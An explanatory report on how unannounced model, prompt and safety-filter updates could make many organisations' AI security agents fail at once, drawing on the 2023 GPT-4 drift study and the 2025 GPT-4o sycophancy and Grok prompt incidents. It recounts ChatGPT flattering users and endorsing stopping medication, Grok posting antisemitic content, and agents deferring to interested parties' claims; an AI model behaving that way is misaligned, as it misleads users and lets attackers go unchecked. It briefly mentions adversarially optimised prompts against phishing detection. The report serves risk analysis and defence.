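# Unannounced model and prompt updates as a cause of simultaneous failures in AI security agents

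## How a security agent depends on components that others can change

A security agent is software that uses a large language model to judge security alerts and, in some products, to respond to them. Alerts are warnings from monitoring tools about suspicious activity on an organisation's network, such as a login from an unlikely country or a server sending out data at night. A team called the security operations centre reviews them. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, put the number of alerts at tens of thousands a day, of which only a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed break-ins. Security companies now sell language models to do the first review.

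A security agent usually involves four parties. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the language model. A cloud host, such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, serves the model over the network, though some developers do this themselves. A security vendor builds the agent on top of the model and sells it. The customer is the organisation whose alerts and machines the agent handles. One company can fill several of these roles. Microsoft, for example, hosts models and also sells security agents.

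Everyone on this list except the customer can change something that shifts the agent's verdicts, and the change can reach all customers at once. A change that takes effect before the customer hears of it is a silent update. One silent update could make the security agents of many organisations go wrong on the same day, much as a faulty content file from the security vendor CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world in July 2024. As of late November 2026, no public report appears to trace an outage in a security agent to a language-model update. The reasons to take the possibility seriously are how these agents work and the documented changes to language models in other uses.

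### The path of one alert

Suppose a server sends a large amount of encrypted data out of the company at two in the morning. It could be theft or the nightly backup. Before any language model is involved, a detection rule, a fixed pattern that an engineer wrote, matches the transfer and creates an alert in the system where the organisation collects its logs.

The security agent picks up the alert and builds a long text request to the model. The request begins with the system prompt, the instructions that the vendor places before every request. These instructions define what counts as an attack, what to check and what form the answer must take. Next come the alert record, a description of the available searches and often some notes from earlier cases. The agent sends all this to an endpoint, the network address at which software calls a particular model. The model returns either a verdict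 or a request for more evidence, such as every transfer from the same server over the past month. If the model requests more evidence, the agent's own code runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends the whole thing again. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop of planning, acting and calling tools as the standard design, with a short-term memory for the current case and a separate longer-term store.

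After some rounds, the model returns a verdict, and ordinary code turns the verdict into an action. The mildest actions are closing the alert or escalating it to a human analyst. Stronger ones are quarantining an email, disabling a user's account, or isolating a machine from the network.

Security products differ considerably in what an agent's verdict can trigger without human approval. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent has relatively limited autonomy. It starts automatically when a supported alert appears, marks and resolves false alarms, and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it finds a real threat. The permissions Microsoft lists for it cover reading data and managing alerts, but not isolating machines. CrowdStrike (2025) went further, announcing workflows in which a language model can determine whether a device should be contained under the company's policies. The press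 release does not include figures on how many customers let the workflow act without approval.

Automatic attack disruption, another Microsoft product, does isolate devices and disable accounts without waiting for approval, but it does not clearly depend on an outside model. Microsoft describes it as an ensemble of graph models, decision trees, neural networks and dedicated small language models, and the company says it validates new detectors and deploys them in stages. An update to another company's general-purpose model would not obviously affect it.

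Many organisations still require a person to review an AI agent's verdict before acting on it. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, and most preferred assistance to automation. But the security chief of an enterprise with more than 150,000 employees had already used a language model to automate parts of incident response, including the handling of alerts raised when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. A manager in the same study expected that people would skip the review once because the tool works, then skip it again, until the model was making the decisions without anyone having chosen that. If so, a formal approval step offers less protection than it appears to.

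### What can change, and who controls it

Suppose the agent closed the two o'clock alert as a backup on Monday, but on Tuesday, with the same logs, it isolates the server. This could be chance, because the model's answers vary a little from run to run. The other possible explanations are changes to the components below.

| Component | Its part in the verdict | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
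| Model weights | The learned numbers that turn a request into an answer | Model developer |
| The snapshot behind a name | A snapshot is a dated version of the model; a general model name can point to a newer one from one day to the next | Model developer or cloud host; the security vendor can often choose a fixed snapshot |
| System prompt | Tells the model what to look for and how cautious to be | Security vendor |
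| Default reasoning effort | Sets how much intermediate work the model does when the request leaves this open | Model developer or cloud host; the security vendor can often set its own level |
| Handling of earlier context | Determines which earlier search results stay in the request as it grows long | Security vendor, or the model developer where its service trims the text |
| Safety training | The part of training that teaches the model what to refuse | Model developer |
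| Safety classifiers | Separate filters that block or divert requests that look dangerous | Model developer or cloud host |
| Serving software | The programs that run the weights and spread requests over many machines | Cloud host or model developer, whichever runs the model |

The table shows who usually controls each component, though contracts can change this. A vendor that runs an openly published model on its own machines controls most of these components, and a customer that builds its own agent controls the ones the vendor otherwise would. A customer that buys an agent running on a hosted model, which is the common case, controls none of them. The vendor can choose a fixed snapshot of the model, known as pinning. This keeps the weights, and with them the safety training, from changing, but the classifiers and the serving software can still change.

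An administrator of Microsoft's triage agent chooses which types of alert it handles, gives it an identity and permissions, and can pause or remove it, but Microsoft's instructions include no setting for the model or its version. Microsoft announced that it had upgraded Security Copilot, the product family that includes the triage agent, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Microsoft advises customers to revisit a monthly list of changes because it continually improves the product.

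The effect of a customer's own tuning also depends on the underlying model. For email alerts, analysts can teach Microsoft's agent by writing feedback in plain language, such as a rule that messages about staff benefits must come from one domain. The agent stores an approved rule as a lesson and uses it as supporting evidence when a similar email arrives. A new model could give that lesson more or less weight even if the customer hasn't changed it.

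Changes to a model's safety training or safety classifiers can disrupt security agents more than other agents, because their ordinary work looks like misuse. Their requests contain malware, phishing text and intruders' commands, which these safeguards are meant to block. A stricter filter that never affects a travel-booking assistant could stop a security agent many times an hour. When the agent receives a refusal instead of a verdict on an alert, the vendor's code determines what happens next. It might escalate the alert to a person, send it to a fallback model (one that answers when the requested model is blocked or unavailable), or leave it in an unmonitored queue.

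### Why a shared change differs from ordinary error

All security tools make mistakes, and customers plan for them. Mistakes from a shared change are harder to plan for, and an invented example shows why.

A security vendor has 1,000 customers, and each customer's agent handles 200 alerts a day. In 0.5% of cases the agent makes a false isolation: it misjudges the alert and cuts a healthy machine off the network. Each customer therefore sees 200 × 0.005 = 1 false isolation a day on average, a nuisance that a help desk can absorb. If the errors are independent of one another, the daily number follows, to a good approximation, a Poisson distribution with mean λ = 1, in which the probability of exactly k errors is

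P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The chance that a given customer has ten or more false isolations in a day is 1 minus the sum of the terms for k = 0 to 9, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ (roughly 1 in 10 million). Across all 1,000 customers, a day when at least one reaches ten would come about once in 25 years.

Then an update raises the error rate to 5%. The mean rises to λ = 10, and the chance that a customer has ten or more false isolations in a day is about 54%. About 540 customers reach that number on the same day. The vendor's total rises from about 1,000 false isolations to about 10,000.

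This would barely change a yearly average. If a bad update is in force one day in every thousand, the long-run mean per customer rises only from 1 to 1.009, while a customer's chance of a ten-isolation day rises almost 5,000-fold. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote an excellent accuracy figure that barely reflects this risk.

The shared cause also weakens the usual remedies. A vendor's support staff can help one customer through a failure, but not 540 at once. Using a second agent as a check also becomes less useful. One engineer whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed imagined a pair of agents in which one points out the other's mistakes, but if both call the same model, an update can change the behavior of both at once.

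The example understates the risk on ordinary days because errors are not independent. A new release of a popular program can set off the same false alert at hundreds of companies in one morning. The example also overstates the risk from a bad update, which would affect customers unevenly because their logs, permissions and agent settings differ. Both corrections narrow the gap between 1 in 10 million and 54%, but a gap remains while so many verdicts pass through one component.

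### Acting wrongly and failing to act

A changed agent can fail by acting against healthy systems, as in false isolation, or by leaving a real attack alone. Practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed described both failures. A wrong escalation can isolate a critical server or block a business partner's domain, and a wrongly handled incident can leave attackers active in the network. In one manager's experience, which was close to the two o'clock case above, a model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because large encrypted transfers at night looked like theft and the model had no information about the backup schedule.

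They disagreed about how much harm a wrong action would do. One analyst was not worried about locking an account by mistake, since an administrator can unlock it the next day, and thought delay was the greater danger. Another considered automated responses too risky altogether. They agreed more about missed attacks, which most feared above all. One security chief summed up the change in what worries them as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A majority wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people.

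Preferring false alarms to missed attacks makes sense for an agent that only recommends actions. When an agent isolates machines by itself, false alarms can cause outages, and an update that makes the model more suspicious makes those outages more likely.

The two failures also differ in how quickly anyone finds out. People notice a false isolation quickly because somebody cannot work. A missed attack looks like any other closed alert, which, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, may receive no further review. Suppose, in the same invented example, that each of the 1,000 customers meets one real attack every ten days, so that 100 attack alerts arrive each day across all of them, and that the agent wrongly closes 5% of these. An update that raises the share to 50% increases the number of missed attacks from 5 to 50 a day. This is a tenfold increase, as in the first example, but about 950 customers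 have nothing to notice that day, and each of the others has one more closed alert among 200.

Some vendors' and researchers' safeguards limit only one kind of error, either false alarms or missed attacks. Microsoft claims a confidence of 99% or higher for the containment actions of attack disruption, measured on production data. This figure is precision, the share of actions that hit a real attack, and does not measure how many attacks are missed. *REFINE* (2026), a research framework for alert-sorting agents, widens the range of false alarms that the agent may close by itself, but requires it to catch every high-risk alert in the cases used for tuning. That guarantee holds only for those cases and the model that the developers tuned, so if the model is replaced, somebody has to run the cases again before relying on it.

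An update can also make an agent stricter about some inputs and more lenient about others. A new version might flag more encrypted transfers and fewer well-written emails, and its overall accuracy could still rise.

### What is missing from the evidence

The absence of a publicly traced failure is stronger evidence against mass false isolations than against missed attacks. If an update had caused false isolations at hundreds of companies in one day, customers would have complained and reporters would probably have covered it, so a failure on that scale has probably not happened yet. Missed attacks are harder to trace to an update, because a customer who discovers a break-in months later would need to know which version of the model closed the alert and may have no record of it. Even the vendor could mistake smaller waves of wrong verdicts for ordinary error.

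The operators hit by the outages of mid-November 2026 gave other causes, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages*. Microsoft blamed a latent software defect together with a surge of Teams traffic and reduced gateway capacity. The US Federal Aviation Administration blamed a router replacement that overloaded its network, JPMorgan Chase blamed a bug in data-centre hardware, and Apple blamed an internal update.

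Thurner and colleagues interviewed practitioners about model drift, and the participants considered it manageable. But almost all of them took it to mean that attackers' methods change while the model stays the same. The definition they were given encouraged that reading, since it described performance that degrades or falls out of line with "evolving security contexts". The interviewers did not ask directly about a provider changing the model while the threats stay the same. Yet 19 of the 25 participants reported using commercial cloud models in their operations centres, and practitioners described routinely moving to the best current model.

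## GPT-4 between March and June 2023: the first widely cited measurement of drift

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had got worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied degrading it. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the answers that an older and a newer version of the model gave to the same questions. It found that some scores had shifted by more than 30 percentage points, whereas an earlier project, ChatLog, had recorded mostly shifts below 5% in ChatGPT's benchmark scores.

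### Two versions, eight tasks

The researchers tested OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They chose the snapshots by name, so the study measures how much the update changed each model's behaviour. It does not show that any change reached customers who had pinned a version.

The researchers left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.1, so some randomness remained. When they ran an opinion survey twice on the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than this randomness would explain.

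The final version of the paper covers eight tasks. The results for GPT-4 were:

| Task | Questions | What counts as success | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 1,000 | Correct answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Count the "happy" numbers in a range (a property of a number's digits) | 500 | Correct count | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions the model should not answer | 100 | Direct answer, labelled by hand | 21.0% | 5.0% |
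| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Any answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | Code runs unedited and passes the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Agent that searches Wikipedia | not stated | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | not stated | Correct answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exact match | about 2 points lower than in June | 27.4% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. Its accuracy on primes rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, and it answered slightly more of the sensitive questions. A model's answers could also change more than its score did. GPT-4 lost about four points on the medical exam, but 12.2% of its answers were different because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

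The researchers suspected that weaker instruction-following caused many of the drops, so they tested it separately. They asked GPT-4 to answer a question about each of 200 paper abstracts with yes or no in square brackets. The March version was scored as complying 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version did put its answer in brackets, but it capitalised the first letter, which was counted as a failure.

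### Why the prime-number result changed

The study became famous for a more dramatic result in the first version of the paper, where Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy on primes had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. All 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero, regardless of whether either model could identify primes.

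For the final version the researchers added 500 composite numbers (numbers with smaller factors), drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. With equal halves, the overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on primes and the accuracy on composites. If the scores on the original primes carried over, the accuracy on composites follows:

March: 2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4%

June: 2 × 51.1 − 2.4 = 99.8%

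The June version was almost perfect on composites because it labelled nearly every number composite. Its overall accuracy of 51.1% is about what random guessing would achieve. The original scores of 97.6% and 2.4% were counted correctly, but they mostly reflected which answer each version tended to give.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, had pointed this out soon after the first version appeared. In their own test on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, all four models were equally bad at the task. The March version listed possible divisors, as if checking them, then declared the number prime without dividing by any of them.

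Their composites were unusually hard, though, because they removed every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About 95% of the composites in that range have such a factor. On ordinary composites, the March version did better than guess. It rejected 16,450 because it is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5. Asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy on the full test from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version ignored the same request and answered only yes or no, and its accuracy stayed at 51%. "Equally bad" therefore slightly understates the March version's ability, and the first version of the paper greatly understated the June version's.

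### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader objection was that the study had measured behaviour and readers had mistaken it for capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. Models acquire most capabilities in pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that developers do not repeat for an existing model. Developers regularly follow it with fine-tuning, which is cheaper and shapes behaviour, including by bringing out or suppressing capabilities. A model's behaviour should therefore shift between updates while its capabilities stay roughly the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought everything in the paper was consistent with this.

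The programming test is their best example. The June version had started to put three backticks and the word "python" before its code and three more backticks after it, which makes code display neatly on a web page. The researchers sent each answer unedited to LeetCode, a website that checks programming solutions, and the backticks made the code invalid. GPT-4's score fell by four-fifths, from 26 accepted answers out of 50 in March to 5 in June, although it had become better at these problems. When a user removed the backticks, LeetCode accepted 35 of the June answers, according to a post in OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*.

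Chen and colleagues included the same comparison in the final version of their paper, where removing the extra text raises the June score from 10% to 70% and leaves the March score at 52%. They still considered the extra text a problematic change, because the prompt had asked for the code only. They also added the composites, four new tasks and the tests of instruction following, and cited Narayanan and Kapoor on the bias towards "composite". In lecture slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor still saw no evidence of a loss of capability, only changed behaviour on certain prompts. The paper later appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (Price 2024, *Journal Article*).

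The critics have the stronger argument about capability. The study can't establish that GPT-4 lost a capability, because when a model calls almost every number composite, its answers don't show whether it could have found the factors. But the critics did not consider the changes harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it is "little comfort" to users to hear that the capability still exists under a different prompt, and that deployed software might break. The developer Willison (2023), in *20th July 2023*, also doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changes every few months without documentation. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had built applications on GPT, described how a developer comes to trust a behaviour that then changes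 without the developer knowing.

The shift in default answers matters for security agents too. Many alerts lack the evidence to settle whether an attack took place, so the model has to default to one verdict. An update that reverses this default would change the verdicts on those alerts without changing how well the model understands attacks. A team that tested the new version only on known attacks could miss the change, because a model that called everything an attack would get a perfect score.

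### A correct verdict that the agent cannot read

The study's Wikipedia agent had formatting problems even with the March version of GPT-4. It used LangChain, a popular framework for building software on language models, which expected each answer to name an action in a fixed format. In one case GPT-4 correctly found that two people were both Democrats but did not use the format, so the agent returned an error message instead of the answer. Such failures help explain the March score of 1.2%. The June version did much better on this task, although the same update broke the format in another program.

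An invented example shows what this could do to a security agent. The vendor's system prompt tells the model to reply with a single JSON object (JSON is a standard text format for data) and nothing else. For the two o'clock backup, the old version replies:

`{"verdict": "benign", "action": "close"}`

The vendor's code passes this to a parser, a routine that turns text into data, and closes the alert. After an update, the model returns the same object with three backticks before and after it. The verdict is still right, but the parser reports an error because the text starts with a backtick instead of an opening brace. The agent retries, gets the same wrapping, and takes the default action the vendor's programmers chose for unreadable answers.

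Suppose the new version wraps 30% of its answers in backticks. For the invented vendor with 1,000 customers, 60 of each customer's 200 daily alerts would then lose their verdict. If the agents pass these alerts to a person by default, reviewing them at ten minutes each adds ten hours of work a day for every customer. If the agents close them by default, they close about 30 of the day's 100 real attack alerts, even though the model may have judged them correctly. If the agents isolate the machine by default, they cut off about 60 machines a day per customer, assuming each alert concerns a different machine. An evaluation that stripped the backticks before grading would not detect the problem.

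The capital letter in the June answers suggests a failure that is harder to notice. If the code isolates a machine when the verdict equals "malicious" and closes the alert otherwise, an update that makes the model write "Malicious" will cause the code to close the alert for every attack the model detects, without crashing or logging an error.

Vendors can prevent much of this. Their code can strip wrapping, ignore capitalization and treat any unknown verdict as an error, and some model services can force answers into a fixed structure. These measures don't help when the verdict changes but the format stays the same.

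### Later comparisons of successive versions

Verdicts also change between newer models, sometimes by more than GPT-4's did. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, using identical prompts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, placed 82% of a small sample on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, released in September, placed 12% there. Human reviewers accepted 31%, so by their standard the older version was far too generous and the newer one too harsh. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share on the accept side fell 52 points between an earlier and a later Opus, and no paper moved up. Rerunning each of the two versions on the small sample moved only one paper across the line per version.

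The two versions disagreed much less about how to rank the papers than about how many to accept. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. If the same happened in a security agent, it might still put the most suspicious alerts at the top while isolating several times as many machines. Stating a typical acceptance rate in the prompt did not correct the difference. When Guo told both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted, Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%.

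Part of the drop came from longer lists of faults. After a rewrite that removed evaluative wording, the later version's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier version. Another model checked a sample against the papers and found support for 83% of the later version's weaknesses and 87% of the earlier version's. The later version therefore seems to have found more real faults and judged the papers more harshly for them. In a security agent, a similar change could mean more isolations without more invented evidence. However, judging a paper depends more on taste than judging many alerts does, and five of the eleven changes from one generation to the next moved the accept share by 12 points or less.

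Tasks with a definite right answer show a similar pattern in individual cases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models on identical questions, with randomness turned off. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, depending on the pair, and the new versions got 10 to 17 of those wrong. Such new errors can occur even when the average score rises.

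Averages can also hide changes in a whole type of behaviour. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 fell sharply on a measure of restraint in giving advice while its overall trend improved, and that GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss. Comparisons can mislead when versions are tested on different scenarios. An early draft of the same paper reported a decline on that measure for Claude Opus 4.7, but the result became an improvement once both versions faced the same scenarios.

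All of these studies compared versions with different names. There is less evidence of change behind an unchanged name, which a customer would find harder to notice. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same general model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes drift under an identifier that had no dated alternative. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of repeats. When the researchers later tried to restore the earlier conditions at the highest effort setting, it reasoned first in every repeat. The paper suggests that the change may have been in a policy about when to reason rather than in a capability.

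A dated snapshot should rule out such changes to the weights, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an apparent exception. An August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o produced a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. The researchers checked the protocol and the endpoint and concluded that only a silent update could plausibly explain the difference. They inferred this from one small experiment, and an effect of exactly zero in every run could also mean that the test could no longer parse the model's answers, as happened to the LangChain agent in 2023.

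## GPT-4o and Grok in 2025: a training update and prompt edits that were withdrawn

Researchers outside a company can detect that a model has changed, but they usually have to guess why. In 2025, two developers withdrew changes to their chatbots and then published explanations. OpenAI had given GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, extra training that made it agree with users far too readily. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had altered the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations in May and posted antisemitic messages in July. Both products were chat services, and neither company reported any effect on security agents.

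### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its release notes, dated Friday, described better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in conversation. Anyone who received the update on Thursday therefore got it before it was announced, and the notes omitted the change that mattered.

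Users soon noticed ChatGPT's excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT seemed to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication. It also seemed to reassure someone who said they had sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster.

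OpenAI first explained the GPT-4o update on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blaming too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found this explanation thin, but compared the longer second one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good outage post-mortem. The second explanation describes how OpenAI trains the model. OpenAI fine-tunes a pre-trained model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

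An invented example shows how a small shift in those weights can change a model's habits. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.8 − 0.5w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the candid answer as long as w is below 0.25. Above that, it favours flattery on every prompt with scores like these.

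The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of each change.

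### Favourable tests and a decision to launch

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, as did A/B tests in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but the release process included no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

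The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because they relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. A security vendor could make the same mistake if it judged a new version by how rarely customers complain. An agent that accepts every innocent explanation would close more alerts and disturb fewer people, so customers would rarely complain until someone discovered a break-in.

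After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman posted on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be complete for paid users later that day.

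OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try updates early.

Five weeks later, on 6 June, OpenAI withdrew another change. It rolled back a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller model, after less than a week, this time because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. OpenAI's release notes report the rollback but not the snapshot's release, so anyone relying on them first learned of the snapshot when it was being withdrawn.

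### Three changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's troubles began with a small edit in February 2025. An employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could read the prompt and pointed the line out, and xAI removed it. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, took this as evidence that open prompts work, according to Fortune (2025).

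In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked Grok about other things received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI did not say when the edit was removed, but it described the incident as happening "yesterday", which suggests that the edit lasted hours rather than days. Grok also cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not at first made clear whether the same edit was responsible.

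Whoever made the May change bypassed xAI's existing review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to prevent unreviewed prompt edits, have staff watch for bad answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on GitHub. xAI did open a public GitHub repository for the prompts of its chat assistant and its bot on X.

In the July incident, an update to code that feeds Grok began adding old, discarded instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The underlying model stayed the same. According to *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025), Grok produced hate speech, antisemitic tropes and extremist content over 16 hours. xAI noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at 3:13 that afternoon.

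xAI's engineers removed and varied parts of the instructions, compared the results, and traced the behaviour to three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another to match the tone and context of a post, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. The instruction about tone led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread even when they contained hate speech. Musk said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The prompt lines had produced a fault much like the one that OpenAI had introduced into GPT-4o through training.

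xAI deleted the instructions and reran simulations of the conversations that had gone wrong. It also added monitoring and checks before release, and promised to publish the new prompt. But publication had already failed to reveal the July change. Willison found that one of the blamed lines appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand. Code assembles the real prompt at the moment of each request, so the public copy showed only what someone had uploaded. A security vendor that publishes its agent's prompt would leave customers with the same uncertainty, unless it also logged the complete text sent to the model.

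### How the two routes differ

Training changes a model's weights, which changes how it tends to respond to a great many inputs, including ones nobody thought to test. No one can identify the new tendencies by inspecting the weights. The developer reverses the update by moving traffic back to the earlier model, provided it kept a copy. This took OpenAI about a day.

A prompt edit needs no retraining and takes effect with the next request. Its effects can be as wide as those of retraining, because the model processes the instructions every time. A prompt edit also caused problems for *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding tool, in 2026. For email agents, *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports failure rates above 97% in detecting phishing under prompts that the researchers had optimised to make the agents fail, compared with about 9% to 20% for people in simulated phishing campaigns.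 A careless edit is unlikely to produce this worst case, but the result shows how much damage wording can do without any change to the model.

A prompt edit is quick to reverse once someone knows which text to change. In February users had found the line for xAI, but in July its engineers had to run experiments to find the text responsible, and they took Grok offline in the meantime. A vendor could also take a security agent offline, but its customers' alerts would then pile up. Before rolling back its GPT-4o training update, OpenAI edited the prompt to reduce the harm, but it still considered a full rollback necessary.

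Pinning helps mainly against training updates. Both of OpenAI's accounts describe an update to GPT-4o "in ChatGPT". Software companies use the models through an API, an interface for programs. In the API, the name chatgpt-4o-latest still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model when the April update came out, The Decoder reported. Software that used this name therefore probably received the agreeable version, though neither account mentions this. The name gpt-4o pointed to a snapshot from August 2024, according to a 2025 post in OpenAI's developer forum, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. An agent that used that snapshot was probably unaffected.

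Developers can still choose a model name whose underlying snapshot changes regularly. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes one that points to ChatGPT's current Instant model, and it recommends GPT-5.5 instead for production use.

xAI said that the July fault affected no other service running on its Grok models. That fits the cause, since a company that builds on the model through an API supplies its own system prompt. For the same reason, a vendor with a perfectly pinned model can still cause a Grok-like incident by editing its own prompt for all its customers.

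Reversing a training update or prompt edit does not change the verdicts already given. For the hypothetical vendor with 1,000 customers and 200 alerts a day each, a prompt fault lasting 16 hours would affect about 133,000 alerts. A training fault lasting five days, roughly the time from the first release of the GPT-4o update to the end of its rollback, would affect a million alerts, including about 500 real attacks. The vendor would have to recheck the closed alerts, and some of the attackers could have finished by then.

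### Would a more agreeable model close more attacks?

A model more inclined to agree may accept an attacker's or employee's innocent explanation of an alert, though this is an inference. In the two o'clock example, the server could be sending stolen data through a program that the intruder has named "nightly-backup" and given a description containing an approval number. An agreeable model may accept that description without looking for the backup schedule that a sceptical model would check.

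Explanations strongly influence alert sorting. In the agent that Tsegai and colleagues built, one model proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The third model's instructions allow it to dismiss an alert when there is positive evidence of a benign explanation, but finding no related threats is not enough by itself. These rules are sensible, but they depend on the model checking who supplied the explanation.

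Models often give in to pressure in other settings too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the question "are you sure?" changed 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The question contains no new evidence, so a reliable judge should rarely change its answer. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a study by Balakavi of an agent that assessed sales leads. When a sales representative with an interest in the outcome contradicted the records, the agent believed the representative in nearly every case. The paper's review of earlier work also finds that alignment tuning, the training meant to make models behave as people want, increases sycophancy under sustained pressure, while larger model size and training in reasoning increase resistance.

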